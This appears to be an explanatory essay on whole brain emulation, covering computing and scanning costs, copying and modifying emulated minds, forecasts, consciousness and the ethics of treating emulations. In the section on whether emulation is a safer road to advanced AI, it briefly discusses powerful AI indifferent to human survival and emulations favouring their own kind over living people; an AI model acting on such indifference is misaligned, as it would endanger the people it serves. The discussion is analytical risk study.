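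Present computers are far from able to run a brain emulation at 1,000 times normal speed. A detailed model advances in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, so at that speed a computer would have 0.1 microseconds for each step. In that time a signal travels only about 20 metres along an optical fibre. The machines could exchange spikes less often, since a spike in a brain takes about a millisecond to reach its target. That would still leave only a microsecond between exchanges, roughly the time a message now takes to go from one machine to another and back. The 2026 assessment *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that present chips could run a human emulation at up to about five times normal speed. Neuromorphic systems such as BrainScaleS run much faster than biology, but only with far smaller networks.

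### Running many copies

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, but someone with an emulated surgeon could make a thousand copies of the file. In Hanson's book, most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people, and many copies exist for only a few hours to finish one task.

Each running copy would need its own memory, however. Schons estimates that even with the simplest neurons, a human brain model would take one to three petabytes of memory. A common AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a model of 1.6 petabytes would need

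1.6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 20,000 chips

The 2026 assessment also estimates about 20,000 chips per emulated person, assuming more detailed neurons but more efficient software. At two dollars per chip per hour, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people, and the chips for a single person could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Better software and hardware could greatly lower the cost of emulation, but they would make the AI models cheaper too.

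Copies of one person also add less than the same number of different people. Suppose that three judges each reach the right verdict 80 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90 per cent of the time. Three identical copies of one judge, given the same evidence, would make the same mistakes, so their majority would still be right only 80 per cent of the time. Copies that had lived apart for a while would disagree more often, but they would still share an upbringing and an education. An owner could avoid this problem by copying many different people.

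Someone could use better chips to speed up a copied brain, or more chips to run more copies of it, without knowing how the brain works.

### Changing the mind itself

Making a copy think better is different, because its owner has to know what to change. Spaun's builders know they could give it a longer memory by storing each digit as a longer list of numbers. The owner of an emulated human would have hundreds of trillions of synapses and no comparable explanation of what limits the person's memory. Arbib's warning therefore applies again at this step, because making a copy more intelligent than the original requires the understanding of intelligence that copying avoided.

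Small chemical changes can easily alter a brain. Alcohol does so, antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a variant of a single gene measurably affects how people think. But hardly any known change makes a healthy adult much cleverer. In Hanson's book, people find only modest ways to tweak emulated minds, and the minds remain recognisably human.

An emulation that became slightly smarter might then find the next improvement itself. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption here the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, the improvements continue. But suppose that a 10 per cent improvement allows only a 5 per cent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on:

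1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Such a series would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Nobody knows which pattern a human brain would follow. Chalmers thinks emulation would probably help people find another, extendible method, and that this method would take them beyond the human level.

### Trial and error on copies

Supporters of emulation can reply that improving a mind does not require understanding it. Evolution produced human intelligence without anybody understanding it, and AI developers improve networks whose inner workings they cannot explain. The owner of an emulation could make a thousand copies, change something different in each, test them all, keep the best one and repeat.

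This might work, but it would be expensive. Testing one altered copy for a month at normal speed would take 720 hours, or about $29 million at the assessment's prices. A thousand tests would cost $29 billion, and evolution involved vastly more trials than that. Backpropagation would be much more efficient, and some neuron simulators can use it, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But training an emulation to score higher on tests would change anything that raised its score, including traits that made it a good copy of a person.

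The experiments would also harm the copies, because most random changes to a working brain would damage it. Most of the thousand would be confused, distressed or prone to seizures, and their owner would discard them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, warns that the first conscious machines could resemble infants with severe mental disabilities who experience their own defects and have nobody to represent them on any ethics committee. A volunteer might agree to the experiments before the scan, but each copy would wake up with its own interests and might want to withdraw.

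Searching this way is acceptable only if the copies feel nothing, or if the changes are small enough that a careful ethics committee would allow them in a living volunteer. Under the second standard, the search would be about as slow as drug research.

### How far off a human emulation is

The scan is the most visible obstacle. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during surgery for epilepsy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, that is 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and the images fill 1.4 petabytes. Images of a whole brain at similar resolution would fill 2 million to 2.8 million petabytes, and collecting them within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

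Software traced the cells in the cubic millimetre, and experts then spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked. At that rate, a whole brain would need

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ hours

or about 150 million working years. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, reduces the human labour about eighty-fold, which would still leave nearly two million working years. He expects software to take over almost all of this work within years. Expansion microscopy, combined with protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, could make the tracing easier still.

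A perfect wiring map would not show how each cell behaves, and researchers can measure little of that behavior in people. During brain surgery they have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Randi's team switched single neurons on and off with light in the worm, but researchers cannot do this in people because it requires genetic engineering. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will never be able to record every neuron in a human brain.

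Modellers would therefore have to infer what the cells do from their shapes and molecules. Encouragingly, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are harder to infer, because the methods that show synapses in fine detail require dead tissue and so record each synapse at only one moment. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal for an hour and then drift away from the person it was meant to be.

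Computers are closer to what the task requires. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China published a simulation of 86 billion simple spiking neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, with fewer than 600 synapses per neuron on average. The researchers guessed the wiring from scans of one team member's brain, which were far too coarse to show cells. The processors spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

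This delay reflects a general trend. Over the past two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled every two years, while the rate at which it can read data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, or ten such periods, that gives

3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000,  1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110,  1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29

This imbalance is a serious problem for a brain model, because every spike has to reach thousands of other cells, many of them on other chips. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would reduce the traffic, but few simulators do this yet.

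Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies. Once researchers could predict a neuron's function from its structure in these animals, they would apply the method to mammals, where they can get the structure but not complete recordings. According to the report's short version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, emulating a brain of under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and is possible within the decade.

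Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, where one of his co-authors works, also expects a human emulation to be a few decades away. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. Most of the people making these forecasts work on emulation or want it to succeed, and Markram's simulated human brain is already years overdue.

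Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many people. This matters for every route beyond the human level. A generic emulation could not be used to make many copies of a particular surgeon, and it is unclear what it would know. It might have to learn nearly everything, as a child does.

### Whether emulation is a safer road to advanced AI

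Some people want to emulate brains because they fear other kinds of AI. Chalmers thinks an AI based on a human would probably keep a human's basic values, which are imperfect in ways people have long experience with. An AI that developers train or evolve from scratch might want almost anything, and if it were powerful and merely indifferent to human survival, he would not expect humans to survive in the long run. He concludes that self-interest gives humans good reason to favor emulation.

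He also lists ways inherited values could go wrong. The wish to survive might lead emulations to care more about other emulations than about living people. Designers might make many copies of one person or adjust a copy's values after starting it. Most routes to higher intelligence involve such changes, so the safety argument is strongest for a copy that nobody has improved.

The 2026 assessment disputes the argument mainly on timing. It expects advanced AI to arrive within 20 years, and probably much sooner, before anybody could emulate a human. Schons is less sure than he was that emulation would make AI safer, because AI is developing so fast. Advanced AI could help with the remaining research, but the assessment estimates that even with superhuman AI, validating the method on mice and then scanning a person would take at least six months to a year.

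Emulations would then have to compete with AI that was cheaper and easier to improve. Companies and governments would have to stop improving that AI while the emulators caught up, and the assessment considers such a moratorium unlikely. Its author made a rough calculation of what $100 million spent on emulation now would achieve. The money would bring emulation forward by about a third of a month. The author gives a 0.3 per cent chance that this would be just enough to get emulations running before a moratorium collapsed, a 1 per cent chance that there is a moratorium and that emulations are useful during it, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time:

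0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million. All three inputs are guesses, and if each were three times larger, the answer would be 27 times larger. The calculation does at least show how many things have to go right.

The assessment also gives reasons to doubt that an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Small errors in the model might act on the person like a drug, leaving somebody permanently drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of a decent person would face circumstances no human has ever faced, with no body and perhaps great power. The assessment adds that developers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model and can test it far more thoroughly. The point about testing is fair, but the owner of an emulation could read its internal states as completely as a developer can read a language model's, and nobody understands either of them well.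 An emulation would have a familiar psychology, but that helps only if the copy is accurate.

Another objection is that partial success in emulation research might produce more powerful AI without human values long before it produced a human mind. Suppose neuroscientists discover the rule by which synapses in the cortex learn, but still cannot scan a whole brain or model its hormones. They could not emulate a person, but AI companies could put the rule into their own systems. Filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning could have the same effect, because a trained substitute for a missing part might make the system more capable without making it more human.

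The assessment estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because AI now takes so little from neuroscience. But a brain learns from far less data than a language model does, and a discovery that explained why could be much more valuable to AI companies than anything they have borrowed from neuroscience so far. Research that only maps the brain's wiring carries less risk of speeding up AI than research into how the brain learns, but an emulation needs both.

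### Consciousness and moral status

A copied brain might also be conscious. If it were, then making, changing and deleting copies would be things that people did to somebody.

In a 1980 paper, the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program could not be enough to produce a mind. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to understand anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese operating a system of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out of the pipes, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He held that minds depend on the particular causal powers of brains, and that a program does not reproduce those powers.

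Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supports this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she sees and feels as before. If she ends up without consciousness, she lost it either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one particular cell out of 86 billion switched it off, which would be very strange. If it faded, then at some point she would no longer experience colour, for example, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that she would probably stay conscious throughout.

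He answers the point about rain in the same way. A simulated storm isn't wet because wetness depends on what a thing is made of, but a simulated computer is a computer because being a computer depends only on organisation. He thinks consciousness also depends only on organisation.

The thought experiment is persuasive but not conclusive. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept that the woman's consciousness fades and say that her reports prove nothing, because the devices would produce the same words either way. Chalmers admits that this is logically possible. The argument also depends on perfect replacements, so it provides little evidence about a rough emulation with simplified synapses.

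A copied brain has a stronger claim to consciousness than a simplified one. If functionalists are right, an accurate enough copy of a conscious brain is conscious, and nobody needs to know which features of the brain are responsible, because the copy has them all. Spaun, Centaur and large AI models share only a few features with a brain. To show that one of them is conscious, somebody would first have to show that the features it shares are the ones responsible for consciousness.

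A conscious copy still might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original man, Dave, alive alongside a conscious digital copy. It is natural to think that the living man is still Dave and the digital one is only a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the living Dave during the scan would turn the copy into him. Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely, so the digital Dave is Dave only if the other one is gone. Chalmers says he is unsure and would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan, which is the kind researchers plan.

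Questions about how to treat emulations will arise much earlier, with animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy. In his words, reported by BioEdge, we should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, an experimenter should avoid hurting an emulated mouse whenever she would have to avoid hurting a living one. Sandberg told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that it is better to be safe than sorry. He suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

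Leaving out pain would also make the copy less accurate, and useless for studying pain. The principle is also hard to apply to crude models. Minnick's team trained 20 simulated flies with a punishment signal, and few people would call that cruel. But their model used a real fly's wiring, and there is no agreed point at which a model becomes accurate enough for the principle to apply. *The Interests of Digital Minds* recommends animal welfare rules as a starting point for research on digital minds, but warns that digital minds may differ from animals in important ways.

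Two such differences are that an experimenter could restore an emulation to its state before an injury and could speed it up. At 1,000 times normal speed, a copy left in distress from Friday evening to Monday morning would suffer for almost seven years. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on how institutions are designed than on individual ethics. For example, laboratories could require someone to monitor every running copy and could limit how long it runs unattended.
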